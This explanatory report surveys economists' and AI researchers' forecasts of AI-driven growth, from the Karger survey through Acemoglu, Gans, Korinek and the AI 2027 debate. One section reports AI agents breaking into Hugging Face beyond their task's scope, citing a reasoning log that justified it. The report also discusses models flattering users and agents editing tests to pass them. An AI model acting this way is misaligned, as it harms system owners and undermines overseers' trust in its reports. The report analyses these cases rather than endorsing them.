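The economists and AI experts agreed almost exactly on how likely AI was to make substantial progress. They disagreed more about its effect on the economy. But even the AI experts expected growth of only 5.3% if machines had surpassed people at most tasks about fifteen years earlier, and no group's median forecast was near 30%.

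The economists expected rapid AI progress to add one percentage point to growth. Karger and colleagues calculate that this would make the American economy 25% larger in 2050 than on the economists' central forecast, which is about as much as it has grown since 2016. The economists also expected 55% of adults to be working or looking for work by then, down from about 62%, and the richest tenth of households to own 80% of all wealth, up from 71%. Unemployment would be only 6%, because most people who lost work would leave the labour force.

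The 80% range of 1% to 7% means that the typical economist saw a one-in-ten chance of growth above 7% and an equal chance of growth below 1%. Economists said growth might be low because a rapid AI transition could cause unrest, war or a mass departure from work. They also gave more familiar reasons, above all that electricity and computers took decades to raise productivity. Other reasons included an ageing population, trade wars, and the time it takes to build power stations and data centres.

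Companies that build AI now consider a wider range of growth rates. The Bennett School of Public Policy's *Why we won’t live in an ‘AI economy’* (2026) cites three scenarios published by Anthropic, with growth of 2.4%, 5.4% and 15.4% a year. The middle scenario is almost the same as the surveyed AI experts' forecast for rapid progress. The extreme scenario is more than double the top of the economists' 80% range, though still well short of explosive growth.

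### Splitting up the disagreement

Do people disagree about growth because they expect different AI, or because they expect different effects from the same AI? Karger and colleagues tried to measure this by splitting up the variance of the forecasts, the standard measure of how widely numbers are spread. They used the rule that

total variance = average variance within scenarios + variance between the scenarios' averages

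If growth depended only on which scenario came true, all the variance would be between scenarios, and if the scenario made no difference, all of it would be within them. Each part splits again into individual forecasters' uncertainty and disagreement between forecasters. For the economists' growth forecasts, the four parts were as follows.

| Source of variance | Growth 2025–2029 | Growth 2045–2049 |
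|---|---|---|
| Each economist's uncertainty about growth in a given scenario | 78.7% | 75.3% |
| Disagreement between economists about growth in a given scenario | 16.1% | 19.4% |
| Each economist's uncertainty about which scenario will occur | 4.9% | 5.0% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will occur | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Disagreement about the effects of AI therefore accounts for more than fifty times as much of the variance as disagreement about its progress. Both are small compared with the economists' own uncertainty. The pattern was similar for every outcome examined, although economists disagreed much more about how many people would still be in the labour force in 2050, where disagreement within scenarios made up 40% of the variance.

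A rough calculation explains the 0.3% figure. A quarter of the economists gave the rapid scenario a chance of 6.7% or less, and another quarter gave it 20% or more. Since they thought rapid progress would raise growth by about one percentage point, increasing its probability from 6.7% to 20% changes expected growth by only 0.13 points. But when all of them assumed rapid progress, the middle half of their growth forecasts for 2025–2029 ranged from 2.9% to 4.5%, a spread of 1.6 points.

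So the result depends on nearly everyone in the sample believing that rapid AI progress has modest effects. If someone expects growth of 30% in the rapid scenario and about 2.3% otherwise, raising their probability of the rapid scenario from 6.7% to 20% raises their expected growth by almost four percentage points. Among people with such views, disagreement about the pace of AI would lead to very different growth forecasts. The decomposition describes why these 69 economists differ from one another, but is much less informative about why they differ from, say, Paul Christiano.

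The method also hides the largest disagreement about AI in the survey. Karger and colleagues asked for ranges only for the rapid scenario and for people's actual beliefs, so they had to combine the slow and moderate scenarios and infer the forecasts for the pair. A quarter of the economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and a quarter gave it more than 60%. The decomposition counts the resulting differences in growth forecasts as disagreement about economics. These differences amount to about a quarter of a percentage point, because the median forecasts for the two scenarios were only 0.6 points apart. Correcting for this would make disagreement about AI look more important, but it probably wouldn't change the ranking, because economists' forecasts within any single scenario were spread over 0.7 points or more.

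Karger and colleagues left out the answers of between 11% and 21% of the economists, depending on the question, because the indirect calculation gave impossible results for them. They also capped growth at 10% a year when pooling the forecasts, to stop a few extreme answers from dominating. That is reasonable in an ordinary survey, but here it means that a forecast of explosive growth counted the same as a forecast of the growth China had in its best decades.

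### Cunningham's opposite conclusion

Karger and colleagues were answering the economist Tom Cunningham, who had concluded a few months earlier that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics". Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) collects fourteen published estimates of how much AI would add to annual growth. Twelve are below three percentage points. The other two are 18 points, from a model by the economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh, and 30 points, from Epoch AI's GATE simulation.

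The assumptions behind these numbers support Cunningham's reading. Korinek and Suh get 18% by assuming that AI can do every task within twenty years. Daron Acemoglu, who has the lowest estimate, assumes that it will take over less than 5% of tasks within ten years. His method would produce an estimate above 0.07 points a year if he applied it to a machine that could do everything.

But some of the models produce different results even for similar machines. In one of the GATE results that Cunningham quotes, world output grows by 12% a year when AI has automated 40% of tasks. In Jones and Tonetti's model, AI does all cognitive work, about a third of the economy, yet output gets only a one-time rise of 18%. The gap comes from the models' assumptions about bottlenecks, idle workers and investment, and better forecasts of AI would not close it. Even GATE alone can produce very different results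 for the same machines. In another result Cunningham quotes, growth exceeds 20% when only 30% of tasks are automated.

The twelve low estimates are also less independent than they look. Researchers at the European Central Bank and the International Monetary Fund (IMF) adapted Acemoglu's method. Like Acemoglu, the IMF team and the Penn Wharton Budget Model, an American forecasting group, used an estimate that only 23% of the tasks AI could do would be worth automating. The Bank for International Settlements took its assumed productivity boost of 1.5 percentage points from two earlier papers on the list. If one shared assumption is wrong, several of these forecasts are wrong. The list also mixes what people believe with what their models produce. At the high end, Ege Erdil, the lead author of GATE, said that he did not personally predict 30% growth within ten years.

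Asking the same people to assume the same AI is a better test, and the survey has the stronger evidence of this kind. Economists who accepted for the sake of argument that AI would surpass people at most tasks by 2030 still forecast ordinary growth. If they had doubted only that AI would become so capable, their forecasts should have risen sharply under that assumption.

Later forecasts suggest the same thing. The institute also runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which polls several hundred experts every month. Karger and colleagues found that panel members in February 2026 gave the rapid scenario a higher probability than the survey's respondents had, but made nearly the same forecasts for the economy.

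Cunningham's case is stronger when applied to what people actually expect. Every group in the survey judged the rapid scenario the least likely of the three, and the economists thought slow progress nearly three times as likely as rapid. Someone with those expectations has less reason to predict a boom, whatever they think about bottlenecks. Doubts about AI could therefore explain much of the economists' central forecast of 2.5%, though not the 3.5%.

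How much people disagree also depends on who they are and what they are asked. In the economists' growth forecasts, each forecaster's own uncertainty made up about four-fifths of the variance. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that among its 339 members, who came from industry, academia and policy, uncertainty and disagreement each accounted for roughly half. Its median expert expected AI to assist in 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the median economist in the survey expected 10%. This gap is about how quickly people will adopt AI, rather than what AI can do or how it affects growth.

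### Who answered, and what they thought the questions meant

Karger and colleagues invited 4,866 economists and AI experts to take a survey, and 147 (3%) finished it. Some turned out not to meet the criteria. Of the 69 economists who remained, 24 work on AI, 43 work on growth and technology more broadly, and two belong to the group the researchers called well known, which included Nobel prize winners. Compared with the economists on the invitation list, those who took part were younger, more often European and less often published in leading journals.

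To correct for this, Karger and colleagues reweighted the economists by experience and continent. If senior Americans made up a larger share of the invitation list than of the respondents, each senior American's answer counted for more. This lowered the growth forecasts slightly and had a larger effect on forecasts of how many people would be in the labour force. Reweighting can only correct for characteristics that the researchers can observe, so it would miss any difference in thinking between economists who accept an eight-hour survey about AI and equally senior economists who ignore the invitation.

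The sample of AI experts is more doubtful because it was smaller and the researchers did not reweight the answers. A superforecaster who took part noted in Bayesian Investor's *FRI’s Forecast of AI Impacts* (2026) that the researchers had listed 2,209 people in the AI industry, including some duplicates, and that 30 had completed the survey. He would have expected AI experts to forecast growth five or ten times higher than they did, and suspected that only employees who saw little effect from AI were willing to take the time. The fee of $100 an hour can't have been much of an incentive for people at the leading AI companies. But his expectation may also have been wrong, because the people who speak publicly for AI companies aren't a random sample either.

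His own answers show how widely the superforecasters disagreed. He put the rapid scenario at 49%, the highest of any superforecaster. In the institute's other survey, he had forecast growth of 32% a year from 2030 to 2050, while the superforecasters' median was 2.5%. Over twenty years, the economy would become about 260 times as large at his rate and grow by a little under two-thirds at the median.

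Bayesian Investor was puzzled that others could accept the rapid scenario and still forecast so little growth, and guessed that many of them imagined AI would stop improving in 2030. The scenarios ended in 2030, but the growth question was about 2045–2049, and Karger and colleagues left respondents to decide what would happen in between. He expected AI and robots to replace most human labour in the 2030s under either the moderate or the rapid scenario, so the distinction the survey was built on hardly mattered to his long-term forecast.

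The forecast dates cause another difficulty. One economist explained that growth would be fastest while firms were adopting AI and would fall once most had adopted it. On that view, a forecast of 3.5% growth for 2045–2049 is compatible with a huge boom in the 2030s that is over by 2045. Karger and colleagues excluded this possibility when they projected the size of the economy by drawing a straight line between the two growth forecasts. This was probably right for most respondents. Bayesian Investor says that the institute's panel had to forecast growth over the whole period from 2030 to 2050, and its members' economic forecasts were much like those in the survey.

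Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents who assumed the rapid scenario may have pictured different machines. They concluded from the written explanations that those who departed from the scenario's description usually imagined better software and worse robots than it specified. Even this small departure could have a large effect, because if robots remain poor, people must still do most physical work, and in a model like that of Jones and Tonetti, that alone would keep growth low. Some of the economists may therefore have been forecasting the effects of a less capable AI than they were told to assume, which would make Cunningham more right than the decomposition suggests.

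The survey also showed historical data next to each question. Karger and colleagues concede that this may have tied the forecasts too closely to the past. A respondent who sees a century of growth near 2% or 3% may think 5% is a bold forecast, and would have to ignore the data to enter 30%.

Bayesian Investor also made a more basic objection to the survey, which treats what AI can do and how fast it spreads as separate questions. A sufficiently capable AI could start new companies staffed mostly by AIs, and these would not have to wait for older firms to reorganise. He thought the two questions could be separated over the next few years, but not over ten or more. If he is right, an economist who says that rapidly improving AI will spread as slowly as electricity did is also making a claim about what it can do, and that belief cannot be classed as only about capabilities or only about adoption,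 however the questions are divided.

### Clancy's explanation

Clancy argues in *Asterisk* that so few people have changed their minds, despite all this effort, because the arguments are weak. People start with a prior, the probability they give to a claim before weighing new evidence, and should move away from it only as far as the evidence warrants. In Jones and Tonetti's simulations, for example, growth heads for infinity under some assumptions and stays normal under others, so readers can't use the model to determine which to expect. Clancy thinks people's priors come from a lifetime of evidence that has almost nothing to do with AI.

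To move a superforecaster in the tournament from a 2.5% chance of such growth (odds of 1 to 39) to a 25% chance (odds of 1 to 3), the evidence would have to be thirteen times as likely in a world heading for that growth as in a world that is not. Nobody has evidence that strong about the year 2080. Ten independent pieces of evidence, each only 1.3 times as likely, would be enough when combined, but repeating the same arguments about bottlenecks and diffusion doesn't add independent evidence.

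Clancy admits that his explanation is partly circular, since one could define a weak argument as one that fails to persuade. The survey gives it some independent support, because Karger and colleagues found that the economists' written reasons depended more on their general beliefs about economies and institutions than on which AI scenario they were assuming. This finding is also compatible with Coey's explanation that economists take bottlenecks seriously and AI optimists do not, since an economist's prior may simply be a strong belief in bottlenecks.

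Weak arguments do not fully explain why the superforecasters' median fell by half, though, since such arguments should have left it near 5%. Someone who learns that a well-informed group puts the chance at 25% might be expected to raise their own estimate a little, even without following the group's reasoning. Perhaps the superforecasters were more impressed by one another's doubts, or had expected the experts to have a better case.

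The two camps also had nearly the same priors in the survey, contrary to what Clancy's account assumes. The economists and AI experts gave substantial progress the same probability, and their central growth forecasts for the 2040s differed by half a percentage point. Clancy's opposing camps come from Cunningham's chart of published forecasts, and people who publish forecasts tend to have unusually firm views. Among the less prominent people who answered the survey, profession did little to predict their forecasts.

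AI Frontiers is more hopeful than Clancy, tracing the range of growth forecasts to three assumptions that already generate testable predictions. The institute likewise expects its survey to show in time whose forecasts were best. Growth over the next few years may not help, however. The economists and the AI experts gave the same median forecast for 2025–2029, 2.5%, so the result cannot favour either group. Even if AI progress is rapid, their medians for those years are 3.3% and 3.7%, which differ by only 0.4 percentage points, and an ordinary recession could change growth by more than that.

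## Acemoglu, Gans and Korinek: the division among economists

Most economists in these surveys gave cautious forecasts, but individual economists can differ widely. Daron Acemoglu of MIT, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, expects AI to add less than a tenth of a percentage point a year to productivity growth. Anton Korinek of the University of Virginia thinks growth could explode within a few years of AI taking over AI research. In October 2026, Acemoglu and Joshua Gans, an economist at the University of Toronto, argued about whether superintelligence is the problem.

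### How Acemoglu arrived at 0.66%

*The simple macroeconomics of AI* (Acemoglu, 2025), first circulated in April 2024, estimated that AI would raise total factor productivity by at most 0.66% over ten years. The estimate relies on a version of a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. When a task becomes cheaper, the gain to the whole economy is roughly the task's share of all costs multiplied by the proportion saved on it. For example, if a bakery spends 5% of its budget on bookkeeping and software makes bookkeeping 10% cheaper, the bakery saves 0.5% of its budget. If it was already spending its money sensibly, rearranging its staff to take advantage of such a small change would save almost nothing more. The theorem is reliable only for small changes.

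Acemoglu took his numbers from other people's studies. Researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania had judged which tasks in each occupation a language model, or software built on one, could speed up substantially. Weighted by wages, these tasks came to about 20% of work in the United States. Another team had found that only 23% of the work computer vision could do would be worth the cost of automating. Acemoglu applied that fraction to AI in general, and 23% of the 20% left 4.6% of tasks.

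For the saving on each task, he averaged two studies of early chatbots. Professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks 40% faster, and customer-service staff with an AI assistant resolved 14% more problems an hour. The average is 27%, but labour makes up only a little over half of what these tasks cost, so the total saving on each was 14.4%. Hence

4.6% × 14.4% = 0.66%

This is about 0.07 percentage points a year. The first draft gave 0.71% in total, or under 0.55% after an allowance for harder tasks, where the right decision depends on context and success is hard to measure. Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024) described a gain of 0.71 percentage points a year as plausible, which is ten times as much.

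Anyone can repeat the multiplication with other inputs. Only the top row of this table is Acemoglu's.

| Tasks exposed | Share worth automating | Cost saved on each | Gain over ten years | Points a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 23% | 14.4% | 0.66% | 0.07 |
| 20% | 100% | 14.4% | 2.9% | 0.3 |
| 50% | 50% | 28.8% | 7.2% | 0.7 |
| 100% | 100% | 14.4% | 14.4% | 1.4 |

Fairly modest changes to the inputs are enough to produce Marginal Revolution's figure, but not explosive growth. Even a machine that could profitably do every task in the economy would add only 1.4 percentage points to annual growth if it saved no more on each task than an early chatbot did.

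Acemoglu excluded superintelligence by assuming that for ten years AI would affect only tasks that researchers in 2023 thought language models could help with. He also left out the possibility that AI would transform science, which he considered unlikely within the decade. His 0.66% is therefore a forecast for a world without superintelligence, and it isn't evidence that superintelligence won't come.

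### The inputs since 2024

All three inputs now look too low. The list of exposed tasks predates AI that can prove new theorems or translate a 500,000-line program. The 23% came from computer vision, where a firm often had to pay for a custom-built system, while anyone can rent a general language model by the month. The two chatbot studies measured how much faster people worked with help, so they are weak evidence of how much is saved when AI does the whole job.

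The productivity statistics fit Acemoglu's forecast better, since total factor productivity has barely recovered. But Jason Furman guesses that AI might already have added half a percentage point to productivity since 2019. If he is right, that is most of the gain Acemoglu thought AI could deliver in a decade. Furman was describing output per hour, which also rises when firms buy more equipment, so the two figures are only roughly comparable.

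Acemoglu's view has changed little. In April, Hemmadi (2026) reported in *Any ‘huge productivity boom’ from AI will take longer than tech expects* that Acemoglu rejected predictions by Dario Amodei and Sam Altman of widespread automation within a few years. In a July essay, *Will AI Replace Workers? Not If We Build It Right*, Acemoglu wrote that AI could completely replace people in less than 5% of work over the next ten years. This is close to his earlier estimate of 4.6%, but that estimate also included tasks in which AI only helps a person.

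Acemoglu's main reason in the essay is that a technology can work well long before it is useful. In 1997 the dictation program Dragon NaturallySpeaking recognised 95% of words correctly, yet consumers gained little from speech recognition for the next two decades. He blames company takeovers, a poor choice of market and incompatible software. He thinks AI also has too few good applications, and that its impressive results in programming and radiology come from unusually clear tasks.

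The example supports his view less clearly than he suggests. At 95% accuracy, a 300-word page contains about fifteen wrong words, so many users may have been waiting for a better program. If so, the delay was partly due to the program's limited capability, and a rapid improvement in AI could shorten similar delays.

Acemoglu accepts that much depends on AI's capability. He told Fortune (2026) in June that very large productivity gains from automation would require "something close to AGI". He is therefore closer than his low forecast implies to Tom Cunningham's view that the dispute is about AI rather than economics. That forecast holds only if AGI does not arrive for about a decade.

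Other economic commentators have criticised Acemoglu sharply. *The Economist* called him "oddly unconvincing" in August, partly because of his work on AI. It also complained about the poor data behind his famous work on political institutions. Mindel (2026) had often made that second complaint herself, but she took his side in *Extraordinary Machine*.

### "Distorted intelligence"

In 2021 Acemoglu told readers to "stop worrying about evil super-intelligence" and focus on the harm AI was already doing. Astral Codex Ten's *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?* objected that he listed present harms and then dismissed the future one without discussing it. It compared this to concluding from today's hurricanes and wildfires that nobody needs to worry about climate change causing famine later.

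By autumn 2026, Acemoglu had set out an argument in *Narrow Metrics Teach AI Agents to Cheat, Hack, and Flatter* (Acemoglu, 2026), which discussed how agents from OpenAI had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, that summer. Many people took the incident as a sign that AI was becoming too powerful to control, but Acemoglu argued that the laboratories were instead producing "distorted intelligence". He saw no compelling evidence that well-trained and well-monitored models would escape control.

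He traced the distortion to reinforcement learning, a training method that rewards a model for scoring well on measures such as user approval, completed tasks or test results. These measures are imperfect substitutes for what people want, so a model may learn to flatter users for approval or cheat to complete tasks. One agent in the Hugging Face attack wrote in its reasoning log that the break-in was outside the intended scope, but that the task was impossible and other agents were doing it. Anthropic likewise attributed its own models' break-ins partly to "recklessness".

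Acemoglu also suspected a deeper fault in how the laboratories train their models. They adjust the same large model for coding, then for legal work, then for advanced mathematics. He thought each round might overfit the model, so that it learned to score well on one measure but behaved worse elsewhere. He wanted simpler measures that are harder to cheat, and models that work only within a clearly defined field. But he admitted nobody can be sure about the cause, because the models are too complex and opaque.

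If Acemoglu's suspicion is right, repeated narrow training should make models behave worse and also make them less capable in general. The break-ins are some evidence of worse behavior. The loss of general capability would turn a model into what Acemoglu called a "brittle house of cards" that is more likely to collapse as people demand more of it, but the evidence is against this. General-purpose models have improved at mathematics, programming and science over the same years, and breaking into another company's computers takes considerable skill. Laboratories could test the idea by giving one copy of a model an extra round of training in a field such as law and comparing it with an untouched copy on everything else.

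### Gans's reply

In early October Acemoglu posted a question about AI on Twitter each day for a week, and Gans answered all seven. Gans (2026) collected the posts in *The Acemoglu-Gans Exchange on AI*. The first question was "Is the problem superintelligence or distorted intelligence?" Acemoglu added that people were confusing intelligence with the independent pursuit of goals. Plants and insects pursue goals too, he wrote, but intelligence is general and suits its surroundings.

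Gans began by agreeing that human choices shape what AI does. In *Prediction Machines*, he and his fellow economists Ajay Agrawal and Avi Goldfarb had argued that somebody always chooses the objective of a machine-learning system. People's preferences shape both the formula that scores a model during training and the ratings its answers receive. Gans thought science fiction missed this because it imagined machines with minds of their own. He shared some of Acemoglu's unease that a few people in the laboratories make these choices for everyone.

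Gans rejected the "or" in the question, arguing that a machine could be "super AND distorted". He cited Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about a machine that is told to make paperclips and pursues this aim at everyone's expense. AI safety researchers have traditionally worried about such machines, which follow a badly specified goal too well.

Gans is right about this. Suppose a laboratory scores an agent by how many tests its program passes. A weak agent can raise the score only by improving the program, while a stronger one may discover that it can also edit the tests. The scoring was flawed from the start, but only the stronger agent can exploit the flaw. Distortion can therefore be a sign of growing ability, so finding it in today's models is no reason to expect their progress to stall.

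Acemoglu's definition does not support the contrast either. If a machine must suit its surroundings to count as intelligent, a system that outwits every human expert while pursuing a harmful goal would not be superintelligent, but people would have just as much reason to fear it.

Acemoglu and Gans disagreed most about the remedy. Gans described Acemoglu's proposal as building walls around the use of AI, much as laboratories contain dangerous pathogens. He objected that this would stop experimentation or leave it to a select few, and that most people would never have used AI under such rules. He acknowledged a bias, because he has a stake in All Day TA, an AI teaching assistant that a cautious regulator would surely have forbidden. He preferred to let people use AI and deal with problems as they appear, arguing that societies have learned to manage people "with all their distortions" and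 can do the same with machines.

This comparison works for AI of roughly human ability. An employer can dismiss a dishonest clerk, and the clerk can't copy himself. But Gans had just insisted that a machine could be both distorted and superintelligent. People might not get the chance to correct such a machine afterwards, so his reply to Acemoglu's question weakens his own case for waiting.

Acemoglu's remedy also has a gap. A law that confined each AI to one field could still permit an AI that worked only on improving AI, because software research is a clearly defined field.

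In his second question, Acemoglu asked how people can say both that AI will change every part of life and that experts should decide its direction. He thought democratic institutions should decide. He rejected the replies that voters are too polarised or understand too little, that competition between companies and countries will keep AI on a good path, and that the industry's leaders are enlightened enough to trust. He assumed only that AI is "half as important" as people say, so his case for democratic control does not depend on whether superintelligence is coming.

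### Korinek's conditions for an explosion

Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when he decided that AI was improving fast enough to deserve his full attention. In April 2024, the month Acemoglu circulated his draft, the two appeared at a Brookings event on AI and work (Brookings, 2024). Korinek, the moderator, told the audience that they were on the cusp of the age of AI. He now also leads research on transformative AI at Anthropic.

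Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, quotes him as saying that "if we fully automate AI research", a singularity in economic growth might follow "within as little as three years". The three years start when AI does all of the research, and they are the low end of his range.

The claim comes from *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026). Korinek wrote it with three others, including Tom Davidson, whose 2021 report set the usual threshold for explosive growth. The paper starts from the problem that new ideas get harder to find. Two feedback loops can make up for this. In the technological loop, progress in one field of research speeds up others. Better software, for example, helps engineers design better chips, which then run more AI software researchers. In the economic loop, higher output pays for more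 research. Growth becomes explosive if the two loops together are stronger than the diminishing returns.

The arithmetic resembles that of Yudkowsky's reactor. Suppose, with invented numbers, that every 1% improvement in technology leads to a further 0.8% through the technological loop. The successive gains are then 1%, 0.8%, 0.64% and so on, which add up to about 5%. If the economic loop adds another 0.3%, each gain is 1.1 times as large as the one before, so the gains keep growing, although neither loop could sustain this growth alone.

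In the paper's simple simulation, which follows recent trends in AI progress, AI does all software research and 5% of the tasks in other sectors, and a singularity arrives within six years. If people still did some of the software research, their work could become a bottleneck. Davidson and colleagues find that bottlenecks do not prevent the explosion if automation advances fast enough. Charles Jones, whose models give bottlenecks a much larger role, would dispute that automation will advance that fast.

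Trammell and Korinek's earlier review of growth models instead emphasizes the automation of production. They found that machines able to do all the work of production, including making more machines, would raise growth dramatically under almost any assumptions. Automating research would speed up the change but might not cause it alone. Wages could rise or fall, because output would grow rapidly while workers' share of it shrank rapidly. If the review is right, robots and factories are at least as important to watch as the AI laboratories.

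Korinek and Acemoglu agree that AI has not yet had a visible effect on economy-wide statistics. Korinek told Cole that "you can't really see AI anywhere yet" in them, and Acemoglu quotes Robert Solow's 1987 joke that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity figures. Korinek thinks that firms are still learning to use AI and that the output of office work is hard to measure. He also points out that investment in AI has grown 2.5-fold in each of the past two years, which would make little sense if AI did not improve. But that growth reflects what investors expect, and investors have overbuilt before.

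Their forecasts differ so much because Acemoglu fixes in advance how much AI can do, while in Korinek's model AI keeps expanding its own abilities. Each forecast could be right under its own assumptions. If people remain necessary in AI research, gains like those in Acemoglu's table are possible, but if they do not, his inputs would be out of date within months. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, the economics blogger Smith (2026) doubts that this is the right thing to argue about.

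Korinek's employer matters most for the condition itself, because outsiders have to rely heavily on the laboratories to judge how soon AI could do *all* AI research. *Supercharging AI into explosive growth*, by Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have both said they plan to use their models to develop the next ones. A company that needs investors gains if people believe the plan will work. This is no reason to distrust the equations, which anyone can check, and Korinek turned to the subject long before AI companies were worth much. Even Anthropic's most extreme published scenario for the economy is milder than Korinek's singularity.

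## Kokotajlo and Narayanan: superintelligence soon or a normal technology?

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, has described month by month how a company might automate all AI research and what might happen next. Korinek's forecast starts at the point where that research is automated. In June 2025 Kokotajlo debated Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton who expects AI to change the world over decades, as electricity did. Neither is an economist, but Narayanan relies heavily on economists' arguments about bottlenecks and diffusion. Bankless released the debate as a podcast, *Runaway Superintelligence or Normal Technology?* (2025). The published transcript swaps the two men's names.

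### From automated coding to superintelligence

Kokotajlo's forecast, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), came out two months before the debate and tells the story of an imaginary company called OpenBrain. In early 2026, AI assistants let OpenBrain improve its algorithms 50% faster than its staff could alone. By January 2027, the algorithms improve three times as fast as they would without AI. In March, a new AI writes code better than any human engineer, and OpenBrain runs 200,000 copies, which do the work of 50,000 top programmers thinking at 30 times human speed. But this only raises the rate of improvement to four times what it would be without AI, because experiments take time and the AI is still poor at judging which ones are worth running. OpenBrain then trains it to choose experiments better. By September, AI outperforms the best human researchers, and by the end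 of the year it surpasses people at every task. The wider economy hardly changes until 2028.

These multipliers apply only to algorithms, which account for about half of AI progress. More computing power provides the rest, so a fourfold speed-up in algorithms makes overall progress only 2.5 times as fast. The story also allows for improvements to run out. If human researchers would exhaust them in five to ten years, AIs working 100 times as fast would do so in 18 to 37 days. The total gain would be the same, but everyone else would have weeks to react instead of years.

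In the debate, Kokotajlo estimated that research would go about 25 times as fast once AI slightly surpassed the best researchers. His team reached this number partly by asking researchers at AI companies how much their work would slow down if they had less computing power. A staff of AIs that think 30 times as fast as people, but use the same computers, resembles a company that runs 30 times as fast with a thirtieth of the computing power. If that shortage halved the speed of research, research would still go 15 times as fast as it does now. To reach 25 by this method alone, the shortage could reduce the speed by only a sixth, which seems too little for a field that depends on large experiments. Kokotajlo combined the result with a separate estimate of the time AIs could save at each stage of research.

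He relied on analogies to estimate how fast the economy could be transformed. American factories switched from cars to aircraft during the Second World War, and SpaceX seems to develop rockets about five times as fast as Boeing. He reasoned that if superintelligent managers were three to five times as fast as SpaceX, they could transform the economy in about a year. This assumes that the American and Chinese governments, each afraid of losing to the other, suspend ordinary rules in special economic zones. The SpaceX comparison shows that a good firm can far outpace a slow one, but it is much weaker evidence about a whole economy, in which every factory would need new machines and materials at the same time.

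### How the dates have moved

*AI 2027* presented 2027 as the single most likely year, but its authors' medians were later. A forecaster who thinks a long delay is possible can have a median well after the most likely year. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* reported in January 2026 that Kokotajlo's team had moved its forecast for autonomous coding from 2027 to the early 2030s and now expected superintelligence in 2034. The article exaggerated the change by comparing a most likely year with later medians. Kokotajlo then moved his own median for automated coding earlier, according to the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that his research group, the AI Futures Project, published in April.

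| Forecast made | Milestone | Expected date |
|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AI codes better than a company's best engineer | March 2027 in the story; 2030 as Eli Lifland's median |
| December 2025 | A company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones | Late 2029 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| April 2026 | The same | Mid-2028 (Kokotajlo's median) |
| August 2026 | A company would prefer AI researchers alone to the world's best human ones without AI | Even chance before 2029 (Kokotajlo) |
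| November 2026 | The same | Probably during 2027 (all the authors) |

The team also compares the story with events. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that measurable progress had gone at about 65% of the predicted pace. The story's takeoff runs from about 21 to 33 months after publication. At 65% of the pace, that becomes 32 to 51 months, or late 2027 to mid-2029. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the estimate had risen to between 70% and 90% by August. They also listed misses, for example that China starts merging its AI projects into one in mid-2026 in the story, but they saw no sign of this.

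The November revision was a response to an eleven-week study of Anthropic by METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. METR estimated that the test scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, and guessed that AI now caused about 80% of the acceleration. 80% of the extra 0.9 is about 0.7, so AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that this was five months ahead of the story.

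The figure is less certain than the change of forecast suggests. 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026) ("Former OpenAI researcher changes his mind"), a Chinese news report, notes that the rate could be anywhere from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how difficult the tests are assumed to be, and that METR removed some of the supporting evidence from the public version. In August, AI's contribution to research speed was well behind the story and lagged most of the team's other measures, but three months later one evaluator's estimate for one company put it ahead of the story. The forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so a lack of dramatic progress in 2027 would not refute them if governments or companies had chosen to wait.

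### Methods, applications and adoption

Narayanan and his co-author Sayash Kapoor set out the rival view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They use "normal" to mean that people can keep control of AI as a tool and that its largest effects will take decades. They don't mean that AI is minor, since they count electricity and the internet as normal too.

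*AI as Normal Technology* distinguishes AI methods from applications and adoption, each of which has its own speed limit. Narayanan's slides for a talk of the same title use programming as an example. A language model is a new method, and a code editor built on it is an application. Adoption starts when individuals use the editor to make simple apps, and it is complete only when the industry has adapted. Narayanan thought software companies might then write a separate program for each customer, and engineers might spend most of their time finding out what customers want. Better models do not speed up this last stage much. Economists in the 2025–26 survey likewise gave slow adoption as a main reason for modest growth forecasts.

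As evidence, Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts how people will behave, such as who will commit a crime or mistreat a child. Most still used decades-old statistical methods, partly because newer systems are harder to test for safety. They also cited a study which found that 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but only for 0.5% to 3.5% of all working hours.

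*AI as Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, a reply from Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, argues that the most eager users determine how fast a technology spreads, and that courts and hospitals are among the most cautious. It cites a study in which 76% of doctors had used ChatGPT for clinical decisions, mostly without waiting for their hospitals to buy anything. More importantly, the first steps in Kokotajlo's chain require only that AI companies adopt their own tools, which they already do. This is the best reply to the argument that AI will spread slowly, because hospitals' caution can't delay research inside OpenAI. It does not help with the last step, in which AI has to spread to mines and factories within about a year.

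Narayanan and Kapoor also argued that some knowledge comes slowly however clever the learner is. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars took over two decades because developers had to expand their driving practice gradually for safety. The AI Futures Project replied that some teenagers drive passably after ten or twenty hours, so a more efficient learner could do the same. But a company has to show that its cars very rarely kill anyone, which is much harder than passing a teenager's driving test and takes a great many miles however quickly the cars learn.

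### Is superintelligence a coherent idea?

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor called superintelligence "incoherent as usually conceptualized". They objected that nobody can place different species, or people and machines, on a single scale of intelligence. The AI Futures Project compared this to proving that no machine can be larger than a human because size might mean height, weight or volume. It replied that the choice of measure matters in close cases, but a jumbo jet is still larger than a person.

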